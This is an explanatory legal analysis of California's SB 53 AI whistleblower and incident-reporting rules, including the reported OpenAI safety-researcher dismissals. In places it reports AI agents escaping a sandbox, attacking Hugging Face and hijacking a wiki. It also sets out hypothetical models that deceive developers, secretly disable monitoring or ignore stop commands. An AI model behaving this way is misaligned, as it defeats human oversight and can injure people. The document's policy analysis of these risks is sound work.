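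The internal reporting process is the gentlest form of enforcement in SB 53, because the company may fix the problem before any official hears about it. The sponsors described it that way to the Senate committee, and pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal processes, so the law would turn an emerging custom into a duty. The quarterly reports make it harder for a middle manager to bury a complaint. The monthly updates help the employee decide whether to go to the Attorney General. She may decide to go, for example, if the company is still considering the matter after three updates.

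But an anonymous channel doesn't always conceal who made a report. If six people worked on a test and one reports a problem with it, their manager may guess who it was. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid a company from trying to identify who made a report, and that the word "reasonable" leaves open who runs the channel. The company's own lawyers could run it, and they owe their duty to the company.

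The channel also has a lower standard of belief than the rest of the law. An employee may use it if she believes in good faith that there is a breach or a danger, which means only that she must be honest, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause for that belief. Suppose she reports an honest suspicion based on a half-heard conversation, and her manager works out who she is and dismisses her. She may have no claim under section 1107.1, even though she used the channel as the law allows.

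The expert group behind SB 53 had suggested that lawmakers might draw on "good faith" reporting. In the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for Assembly members before the final amendments, the sponsors said the bill mirrored this recommendation, which is true of the internal channel but not of reports to government. The stricter standard matches section 1102.5, which Californian courts already know how to apply. It also partly answers a complaint in the same analysis from the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, that the definition of catastrophic risk was so vague that it left room for "subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators". But these arguments concern accusations that reach the state, and they don't justify letting a company punish an employee for an honest mistake in a report made through its internal channel.

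### If the company retaliates

An employee whose company punishes her for a protected report can sue, and the rules of proof favour her. She must first show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons without the report.

Suppose a company dismisses an engineer two weeks after she reports a breach, and blames missed deadlines. The court finds that the report played some part, but thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway. That would be enough in most civil cases, where a party only has to show that its account is more likely than not. Here the company needs clear and convincing evidence, which means showing that its account is highly probable, so it would probably lose. The same standard applies when an employee sues under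 section 1102.5. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide to Californian employment law, notes that in 2022 the state's Supreme Court settled which test applies to those claims.

An employee who sues can also ask for an injunction while the case continues, such as one that stops the company from dismissing her. The court needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and must consider whether refusing it would deter other employees from reporting. An appeal doesn't suspend the injunction. If she wins, the court may order the company to pay her lawyers' fees.

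The law is less clear about what money an employee can recover. SB 53 does not mention back pay or damages, and Luskin expects expensive litigation over the question. She adds that the law still lets companies rely on arbitration agreements, which would send a dispute to a private arbitrator. In *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), its advice to employers, the law firm Greenberg Traurig assumes that covered employees can claim damages for any harm they suffer. A notice from the California Department of Industrial Relations lists reinstatement, lost wages and civil penalties for breaches of section 1102.5.

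Those penalties are small. Section 1102.5 caps them at $10,000 per employee for each violation, paid to the employee. SB 53's own penalty of up to $1 million doesn't apply to retaliation. A company could owe up to $1 million for ignoring its framework but at most $10,000 in penalties for firing the engineer who reported it. For the smallest developer that the law classes as "large", $10,000 is 0.002% of annual revenue.

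Even that penalty may not be available to every covered employee. The Institute for Law & AI treats it as part of SB 53's protections, but section 1102.5 provides it only for violations of "this section". An employee whose company punished her for reporting a danger that broke no law would be suing under section 1107.1, so she might not be able to claim it.

Damages are likely to deter a company more than the penalty. If the engineer earned $600,000 a year and took a year to find another job, her lost pay alone would be sixty times the maximum penalty. The company would also have to defend its conduct in public, unless the case went to arbitration. But she would have to be willing to sue a rich company. According to the early September analysis, the bill did not clearly specify which public body would enforce the whistleblower provisions, though the state's Department of Justice might bear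 some of the cost.

### Three employees with something to report

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to get an outside assessment before using a new model extensively inside the company. A safety engineer discovers that her colleagues have been using one for a month without an assessment. She is very likely a covered employee, and she has reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaching its duty to follow the framework. She can use the anonymous channel, tell her manager or go straight to the Attorney General. Section 1102.5 also protects her if she tells OES.

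Her position would be weaker if the promise appeared only in a voluntary policy, since SB 53 doesn't require companies to follow those. She would then have to argue that the company had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, or that the missing assessment had itself created a catastrophic danger. A framework that promised outside assessments only "where appropriate" would also weaken her position.

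Next, suppose the company hires a self-employed biologist to *red-team* the model, which means trying to make it misbehave so that the company can fix its weaknesses. She finds that it gives expert help with making a dangerous virus and learns that the company plans to release the model anyway. She may have better evidence of a catastrophic risk than anyone on the staff, but neither section protects her because she is not an employee. The company can decline to hire her again, and SB 53 doesn't stop it from holding her to a non-disclosure agreement.

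She has a few options, none of them good. If she had worked full-time for the company on a long contract, she could argue in court that she was an employee. If an agency had supplied her, section 1102.5 might help, because its definition of an employer includes some companies that use another firm's workers. But it would help only if she were reporting a breach of law. She could also write to OES, which accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public. But a dangerous answer in a test is not normally an incident under the law, and OES doesn't have to review what the public sends.

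The third employee works on the safety of AI agents. She fears that one of them could act without supervision and disable the equipment at a hospital, killing about 20 patients. She is a covered employee, but 20 deaths are too few for a catastrophic risk. Unless the company is breaking some other law, neither section protects her if she tells the Attorney General or even her own manager. She would be protected if she could reasonably estimate that a single failure would hit several hospitals and kill 60 people, but she might not be if the same 60 people would die in separate failures over a year.

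An employee may also have a claim outside these statutes. Luskin points out that California's courts already let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy, and thinks this gives AI workers significant rights without SB 53's thresholds. But a frightened employee would have to know this case law and trust a judge to apply it to her. New York's whistleblower law covers a danger of significant harm to even one person, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

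### What the legislature narrowed and why

Earlier versions of the bill would have helped the biologist. According to the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, the early drafts protected contractors, directors and company officers as well as employees. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July version, describes a further clause for outside firms that assess or manage catastrophic risk. The clause would have barred developers from using contracts to stop these firms or their staff from going to the Attorney General.

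Both had been removed from the bill by September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the removal of contractors among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. One argument for removing them is that these are employment protections, and reinstatement and lost wages don't fit a contract between two businesses very well. Greenberg Traurig warns developers that California defines "employee" broadly and sometimes treats two companies as joint employers, so some people a company calls contractors may still be protected.

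That defence is weak for the clause about outside firms, which would only have stopped developers from gagging an evaluator, not from dropping one they no longer wanted. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* argues that outside evaluators are best placed to oversee models because they don't face the same conflicts of interest as employees. Evaluators have their own conflicts, since they may depend on a developer for access and fees, but that dependence is another reason to protect them.

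Protecting only covered employees when they report lawful dangers is easier to justify. The people responsible for these risks understand them best, so the Attorney General should receive fewer reports based on misunderstandings. Other employees still have section 1102.5. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), comments on an early version of the expert report, stressed that this older law already applied to AI companies, so new legislation mainly had to fill the gaps. But someone in another job may see a danger first. An engineer who builds a product on top of a model may notice before the safety team does that the model is deceiving its developers. She can tell the safety team, but if no law has been broken, neither section stops her manager from punishing her for doing so.

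The high threshold was deliberate too. In July the Assembly committee explained that the threshold would confine the law to "only the most dire situations", which suited a bill it called "light-touch". The threshold was then 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final law lowered it to 50. But the July version also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", while the final law counts only harm from a single incident. The amendments therefore made it easier to report one large accident but harder to report a series of smaller ones.

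The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further on most of these points. According to OnLabor, a blog on labour law, it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and wouldn't be limited to frontier developers. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, it would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths.

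SB 53 does not pay people to come forward. An employee can receive the $10,000 penalty only after her company has retaliated, and she gets no share of what the Attorney General recovers. In their letter to the Senate committee, the sponsors attributed silence to restrictive contracts and fear of dismissal, and the law addresses both. At current penalty levels, a reward would also be modest. Even 30% of the maximum would be $300,000 per violation, which is not much for someone who might lose a career in a highly paid industry.

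Neither section protects an employee who goes to the press, even if she believes that a disaster is imminent and the Attorney General has ignored her. The legislature kept reports within government because it found that they may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident if it became public. This reason is convincing for a report that explains how to make a model design a weapon. It is much less so for a report that a company skipped a test, which an employee could describe without helping anyone do harm. SB 53 doesn't protect her for telling a newspaper about either one.

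## Whether insiders come forward

### The warnings of 2024

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. He stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity if he refused. He did refuse, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that the law had offered him little protection.

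That June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted in *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn*. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements and let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. If those routes failed, they wanted companies to tolerate public disclosure. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

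SB 53 later met some of these demands, but it did not add an independent expert organisation to the list of permitted recipients or protect insiders who go public.

Internal reports carried risks too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, says he wrote a memo criticising the company's security and shared it with the board after a major incident. OpenAI later fired him for leaking information. In his account, which thezvi summarised in *OpenAI #8*, the company told him it would not have fired him without the memo.

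In the *Letter to OpenAI* from Senator Schatz's office, senators asked whether OpenAI itself banned retaliation and provided channels for whistleblowers, as it required its suppliers to do. The company has since published its policy on raising concerns. When the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, graded seven AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. SB 53 doesn't require large developers to publish the rules of their internal channels, so outsiders may not know who reads the reports.

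A published policy doesn't guarantee how a company will act in a particular case. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had recently opposed a product launch and warned about risks to children. The company denied that her dismissal was linked to her concerns and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 was already in force, but her concerns probably fell outside its definition of catastrophic risk, so it would have protected her only if she had reported a breach of law.

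### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had taken part in the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in to examine it. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

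OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. Early reports said they had shared it with an outside safety organisation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. On 9 October the company said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it has not disclosed the specific violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face attack.

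OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The three gave their own account on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they never dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Each describes a different situation.

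Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, nobody had run an investigation like this before, the company was developing its internal policies as the work went on, and he made every effort to follow them.

Wang says the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside hers. The letter says she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive one.

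Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models *monitorable*. Developers can check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs that it plans to misbehave, but new designs could make this harder. He says board members and senior executives knew about the work, that he kept his managers informed, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

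They also deny leaking to The Information, a technology news outlet that published an article on 1 September about the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

The two accounts agree on some of the basic facts. Korbak agrees that he communicated closely with METR, Wang agrees that she opened an executive's email, and Balesni agrees that he shared documents with outsiders. They disagree with OpenAI about whether this broke the rules. The company calls its policies clear, while the letter describes norms that were still changing. The policies and the messages the three sent would help settle that dispute, but they would not be enough to establish OpenAI's motive, since a company can enforce a real rule selectively against people whose views it dislikes. It is also possible for an employee with sincere safety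 concerns to break a reasonable rule.

The three say the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an interest in saying so, and they no longer work there, but the effect is plausible even if OpenAI acted properly. Employees who don't know why a colleague lost her job have to guess which behaviour to avoid, and they could easily conclude that they shouldn't work with outside evaluators. The letter asks OpenAI to set out exactly how staff may work with such organisations. It also asks the company to keep chief executive Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

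### Telling an outside evaluator

SB 53 does not protect an employee for telling METR about a danger, because METR is a private organisation outside her company. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations. He thinks there probably shouldn't be one, but he withheld judgement on whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the three.

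Section 1102.5, the older whistleblower law, applies whether or not disclosure is part of the employee's job, according to the text in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024). That helps a compliance officer whose job is to report breaches to the government, but it does not add private evaluators to the permitted recipients, even for employees whose job includes speaking to them.

Suppose an engineer discovers that her company gave an evaluator only a tenth of the relevant records, and that its transparency report describes the access as complete. Neither section protects her if she sends the missing records to the evaluator, though both probably do if she tells the Attorney General that the report is misleading. But the evaluator could judge much better than the Attorney General's lawyers whether the missing records mattered, and she may want the evaluator's opinion before she accuses her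 employer of breaking the law.

An employee in a dispute like OpenAI's might have other claims under Section 1102.5, which also forbids retaliation against someone the employer merely believes has made a protected report or may make one. The section protects employees who give evidence of a breach to a public body conducting an investigation, too. The Attorney General issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in the same week that news of the dismissals broke, so employees who answer his investigators' questions about possible breaches should have that protection.

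Korbak, Wang and Balesni would have to connect their dismissals to a protected report. Their letter does not mention a report to the government. They may have raised concerns with managers, which can count if the concerns were about a breach of law or, for covered employees, a catastrophic danger. A general worry that models are becoming harder to monitor might not qualify. If they did make the connection, OpenAI would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Even a temporary injunction under SB 53 would not stop a company from dismissing someone for unrelated misconduct, so a court would still have to decide whether the information rules were the real reason for the dismissals.

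There is a good case against protecting every disclosure to an evaluator. Details of a developer's infrastructure could help a thief steal its models. A company that cannot control what its staff hand over may also refuse to let evaluators in. A narrower rule could avoid most of these problems by protecting only disclosures to a short list of approved evaluators who have agreed to keep the information secure. This arrangement would be close to the independent expert organisation called for in the 2024 letter.

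### What rewards did for fraud cases

Finance has much better evidence on what makes insiders speak. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find who exposed each one. Employees accounted for about 17% of detections, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets.

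They then compared healthcare with other industries. Under the federal False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. These rewards matter most in healthcare, where the government pays a large share of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries.

The difference is large, but healthcare is unusual in other ways. For example, a false bill leaves a paper trail, and many clerks and nurses may see it. The sample also contains only frauds that were discovered, so it cannot show how many employees kept quiet about the rest.

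Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, came closer to showing cause and effect by studying appeals court decisions that changed whistleblowers' financial incentives under the False Claims Act. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits. The government joined a larger share of them, and a larger share ended in settlements. If rewards had mainly attracted people with weak claims, we would expect those shares to fall.

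The SEC's programme pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in cases where the sanctions exceed $1 million. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, it received about 25,000 tips and paid $255 million to 47 people. Two people sent more than 14,000 of those tips, but the remaining 11,000 or so would still be a lot for a state office with few AI specialists to read.

Rewards compensate whistleblowers for the risk to their careers. Of the employees Dyck and colleagues could identify as whistleblowers in fraud cases, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly.

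### Why AI employees have more to lose

Copying the SEC's whistleblower award programme would achieve little in California, because the SEC pays awards only when sanctions exceed $1 million, and SB 53's maximum fine for one violation would not exceed that amount.

Even a scheme without that minimum might not persuade someone with a large equity stake. Suppose an engineer would receive 30% of a $1 million fine, or $300,000, and thinks there is an even chance that the Attorney General would win. Suppose too that she would lose $2 million in equity if the company dismissed her, about what Kokotajlo risked. Reporting pays only if:

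0.5 × $300,000 > chance of dismissal × $2 million

The left side is $150,000, so the reward is too small if she thinks the chance of dismissal is above 7.5%. She might recover some of the loss in court, but that could take years.

Even if she kept her job, she could lose money by reporting. If she held the same $2 million in shares and her report made them fall by 10%, she would lose $200,000, more than the expected reward. An accountant who exposes a fraud may own shares too, but AI companies pay many of their researchers largely in equity, whose value depends on the company's continued growth.

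Some people will speak anyway. Kokotajlo was prepared to give up the money, and Korbak and colleagues mention a petition called Pacing the Frontier that 394 OpenAI employees signed. A company would find it harder to punish 394 people than one, and employees can sign a petition without accusing a manager of breaking the law. But a petition is much less useful to an enforcement agency than one document that shows a breach.

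The kind of wrongdoing matters as well. An accountant can point to an invoice for work that nobody did, and an employee who knows that her AI company skipped a test is in much the same position. An AI researcher who fears what a model might do has to defend a forecast. She may put the chance that it helps someone to cause mass deaths at, say, 2%, while a colleague with the same test results puts it at one in a million. We can therefore learn more from the fraud studies about broken promises under SB 53 than about dangers.

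Family ties can make reporting even riskier. The Institute for Law & AI notes that spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI, and that SB 53 does not protect a whistleblower's relatives. If the engineer's husband works for the same company, her report puts both their incomes at risk.

### Federal and European alternatives

Congress could fill some of these gaps. Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act had not become law by August 2026, but in June he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave these protections their best chance of a vote. The Great American AI Act, a broader bipartisan draft, also has whistleblower provisions.

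Grassley's federal bill would make it easier to report a danger before anyone gets hurt. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model under test might break out and attack another company, and who told the government. SB 53 would protect her only if the danger counted as a catastrophic risk or she could point to a breach of law. The federal bill does not require the risk to be catastrophic. It would also stop companies from using agreements signed in advance to force whistleblower disputes into private arbitration. But it would not obviously help someone who took her concerns to METR, because the outside recipients it lists are also public officials.

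The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, opened an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. People can use it to report suspected breaches and answer follow-up questions anonymously. From 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive was due to protect people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers self-employed contractors as well as employees, extends to relatives who might suffer retaliation at work, and in some emergencies protects people who go public.

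An engineer in San Francisco could use the European channel, but European protections might not apply to a job in California. Section 1102.5 protects reports about breaches of state, federal or local rules, which do not include the AI Act. To be protected by that section, the engineer would need to show that the same conduct also broke an American law and that a foreign regulator counts as a government agency under California law.

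### What the silence in 2026 means

By early December 2026, no retaliation claim under SB 53's new sections and no employee tip to the Attorney General about a breach of the law had become public.

The nearest case is Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI and its parent, SpaceX. Kim joined xAI in 2024 and worked on *post-training*, the stage at which developers shape how a finished model behaves. He claims that the company fired him after he repeatedly warned its leaders that its chatbot, Grok, posed discrimination and public safety risks, according to Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026). BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* reports that he was fired days before he was due to present his findings to the company's leaders. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

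The case cannot test SB 53, because xAI dismissed Kim in September 2025, before the law took effect in January 2026. The claims in the *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) rest on section 1102.5, other general employment law and the Unfair Competition Law, California's statute against unlawful business practices. SB 53's new sections might not have added much anyway, because a chatbot that discriminates may break the law but doesn't pose a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

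The most prominent insider of the year bypassed official channels. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and his resignation letter was viewed more than 100 million times on X within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). He warned that AI could escape human control, and members of Congress responded by calling for new rules, as BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported. In October he was due to testify before New York City Council, whose speaker had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). A warning like this can sway legislators, but it is much less useful to the Attorney General, who needs evidence that a particular company broke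 a particular duty.

People may be using the law even though there are no public cases. Covered employees' reports are exempt from public records requests, and companies may quietly fix problems that employees raise internally. Lawsuits also take time. Kim sued about nine months after losing his job, so someone dismissed in the summer of 2026 might still be talking to lawyers.

Nor would a count of tips show how well the channel works, because it depends on two things that the state cannot see:

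number of tips = breaches that employees notice × share that they report

The number of tips the Attorney General receives doesn't alone show how often employees report the breaches they notice. Two tips in a year could mean that employees noticed two breaches and reported both, or that they noticed twenty and left eighteen unreported. Zero tips could mean that companies obeyed the law or that their employees were too frightened to speak.

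In at least one case, people inside a company knew about an incident before the public did. Nolan describes how OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, which the company reportedly knew for months before independent researchers revealed it. This doesn't prove that SB 53's channel failed, because the law may not have required OpenAI to report the hijacking, and an employee may have told the Attorney General in private.

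SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish anonymised totals of covered employees' reports every year, starting on 1 January 2027. The totals would be more informative if he also examined breaches that came to light in other ways. For each breach, investigators could ask which employees had known about it, whether any had reported it, and what had stopped the rest.

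## What developers must report to the Office of Emergency Services

Even if no employee comes forward, OES should learn of some problems from developers' incident reports and their summaries of risk from internal use. Both depend on the developer noticing a problem and deciding that the law covers it.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The definition is in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code. The middle column of the table follows the statute's text, and the labels on the left and the examples on the right are illustrations.

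| Label | What must happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, results in death or bodily injury | A thief copies a model and uses it to disable a hospital's equipment, and a patient dies |
| Catastrophic harm | Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | A model helps a group make a nerve agent that kills 80 people |
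| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | An agent ignores a command to stop and injures a laboratory technician |
| Deception | A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | A model secretly disables the software that monitors it while it works on dangerous viruses |

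Compromised weights or loss of control must be reported if even one person is injured as a result. The statute does not settle how much harm must result from a catastrophic risk before it must be reported. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so the natural reading is that the harm must reach that scale. But if a model helps someone make a weapon that could have killed thousands, and it kills three people, one could argue that the risk materialised and that the three deaths resulted from it.

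Deception is the only category that doesn't require anyone to be harmed, so it is the only one that can give the state advance warning. It is also easy to overlook. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*, a law firm's guide, lists only the other three categories. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the legislature's own briefing for an August 2026 hearing, also omits deception and describes the duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

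The statute doesn't define "loss of control" either. At the August hearing, John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, told legislators that the term has both technical and legal meanings. He said the company considers several factors, including whether a model is still pursuing the objective it was given and whether humans could contain it (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026, hearing transcript). Under that approach, a company might conclude that an agent that broke into a stranger's computer was under control because it was still trying to finish its task.

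### Whether property damage counts

Summaries of SB 53 differ on whether stealing or tampering with a model's weights is a critical safety incident when it causes only property damage, probably because the law defines the term twice. The definition in the Business and Professions Code, which governs companies' reports, covers access to weights "that results in death or bodily injury", while the one in the Labor Code's whistleblower sections adds "damage to, or loss of, property".

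Property damage from compromised weights therefore doesn't trigger a report to OES unless it is large enough to count as catastrophic harm. The law firm Goodwin's summary of what companies must report is correct on this point, although it appears to quote the Labor Code version. It leaves out the words about property that come next.

The wider definition only affects which employees are covered. If a thief copied a model and used it to steal $40 million from banks, the developer still wouldn't have to tell OES about the theft.

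The final law narrowed three reporting requirements in the July 2025 version of the bill, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed. That version would have required developers to report unauthorised access to model weights even if it harmed nobody, loss of control that damaged property, and deception by a model whether or not it increased catastrophic risk.

The change matters most for stolen weights, because a developer can't take back a copied model and the thief may not use it for months. The July text would have required the developer to report the theft within 15 days of discovering it. Now the developer must report it only if somebody gets hurt and the developer learns that its stolen model was involved. If a model is stolen in January and nobody is hurt until June, the state loses five months in which it could have warned likely targets.

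### Incidents during evaluations

Some press coverage suggests that nothing a model does during a safety test is reportable. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also described the reporting duty as covering incidents outside an evaluation.

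The statute mentions evaluations only in the deception category. If a developer loses control of a model during a test and somebody is injured, the developer must report the incident, whatever the test was for. The same rule applies to the categories for catastrophic harm and compromised weights.

Even for deception, the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". For example, if researchers test whether a model will switch off its monitor when given a reason and an opportunity, and it does, the company does not have to report it. This exclusion is sensible, since developers would have a reason to run fewer of these tests if they had to report every one that elicited the behavior.

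Suppose the researchers are testing how well a model writes chemistry software, and the model falsifies its activity log to hide what else it has been doing. The exclusion shouldn't apply, because they didn't design that test to elicit deception. The company would have to report the incident if the deception also demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Tests of hacking ability are harder to classify, because evading monitors is part of hacking. A developer could argue that it designed such a test to elicit this behaviour. But the law's wording better supports the opposite reading. It refers to deception "against the frontier developer", and a test that asks a model to break into a practice target is not obviously designed to make it deceive the company running the test.

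### From discovery to report

Suppose that on 1 March an AI agent running a developer's laboratory equipment ignores a command to stop, and a technician is burned. The engineers at first blame a faulty valve. On 10 March they read the agent's logs and realise that it ignored the command.

The developer must report to OES within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident". The developer knew about the injury on 1 March, but it can reasonably say that it discovered the loss of control on 10 March. The report would then be due on 25 March. The statute sets no deadline for working out what happened, so a company that investigates slowly may get more time to report than one that reads its logs on the first day.

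If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to report it. This might apply if the same agent were still running equipment in another building. The section reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site, requires the developer to tell whichever authority is appropriate, such as the police or a public safety agency, though Goodwin writes that this report goes to OES. A cautious developer would also send OES a separate report within the 15 days.

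The 24-hour rule applies only after a critical safety incident has occurred. Outside the deception category, that means someone has already suffered harm. A developer that learned its model was likely to injure people in two days would have no duty under this rule to warn anyone, unless the model had also deceived it in the way the definition describes.

OES's reporting form must ask for four things:

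1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. a short and plain statement describing it;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The developer in the example could satisfy this in a few sentences. The statute doesn't expressly require the developer to name the model, explain the cause or describe what it has done to prevent another injury. If the developer learns more later, it may amend the report but doesn't have to. However, it can't make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk in the report, because the ban on such statements has no exception for reports to OES.

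The second item is useful because it makes the company explain how it interprets the definition, but the company has to do this only when it decides that an incident qualifies. If it decides instead that the valve caused the burns, SB 53 doesn't require it to send that reasoning to anyone, so officials don't see the borderline cases that companies resolve in their own favour.

Developers submit reports through an online portal run by the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a part of OES that shares information about cyber threats with other agencies and businesses. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* invites members of the public to use the portal too. A technician injured in an incident could report it, and so could a hospital attacked by a rogue model, though OES doesn't have to review reports from the public.

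Developers may one day be able to comply with California's reporting section by following federal rules instead. OES can designate a federal law or guidance document for this purpose if its reporting standards are at least as strict. A developer that chose to follow the federal standard but failed to meet it would breach SB 53. Jonathan Snow, OES's deputy director for homeland security, told the August hearing that the federal government had yet to provide a nationwide framework for catastrophic AI risk.

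### Who may see an incident report

The public records exemption keeps incident reports from journalists, campaign groups and even victims. Before passing a report to another part of government, OES and the Attorney General must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

The July version of the bill sent incident reports directly to the Attorney General. The final law sends them to OES, which may share them but doesn't have to forward them to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue. The law also doesn't require anyone to tell the victims. KQED contrasts this with California's data breach law, which requires hacked companies to disclose breaches.

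From 1 January 2027, OES must send the legislature and the Governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The law covers perhaps five to eight companies, so if OES reported that one developer had lost control of a model and injured a technician, many people in the industry could guess which developer it was. OES might have to choose between a report that identifies companies and one too vague to learn from.

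### Summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 requires large developers to send OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their models. They must do this quarterly unless they give OES a different schedule in writing. The state relies on these summaries to learn about models that a company is still using privately, because transparency reports come only with a release.

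A company must submit a summary of "any" assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the reporting clause doesn't itself require the company to make one. That duty has to come from the company's framework, which must describe how it assesses and manages this risk. A company that commits in its framework to a full assessment every quarter is in breach if it skips one, while a company that commits to an assessment "when appropriate" may have little to summarise.

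The statute doesn't list what a summary must contain. Its redaction clause applies to documents that a developer publishes, and the summaries go privately to OES, though Goodwin suggests that companies may redact them to protect trade secrets. A developer hardly needs the clause anyway, since it decides what to put in the summary.

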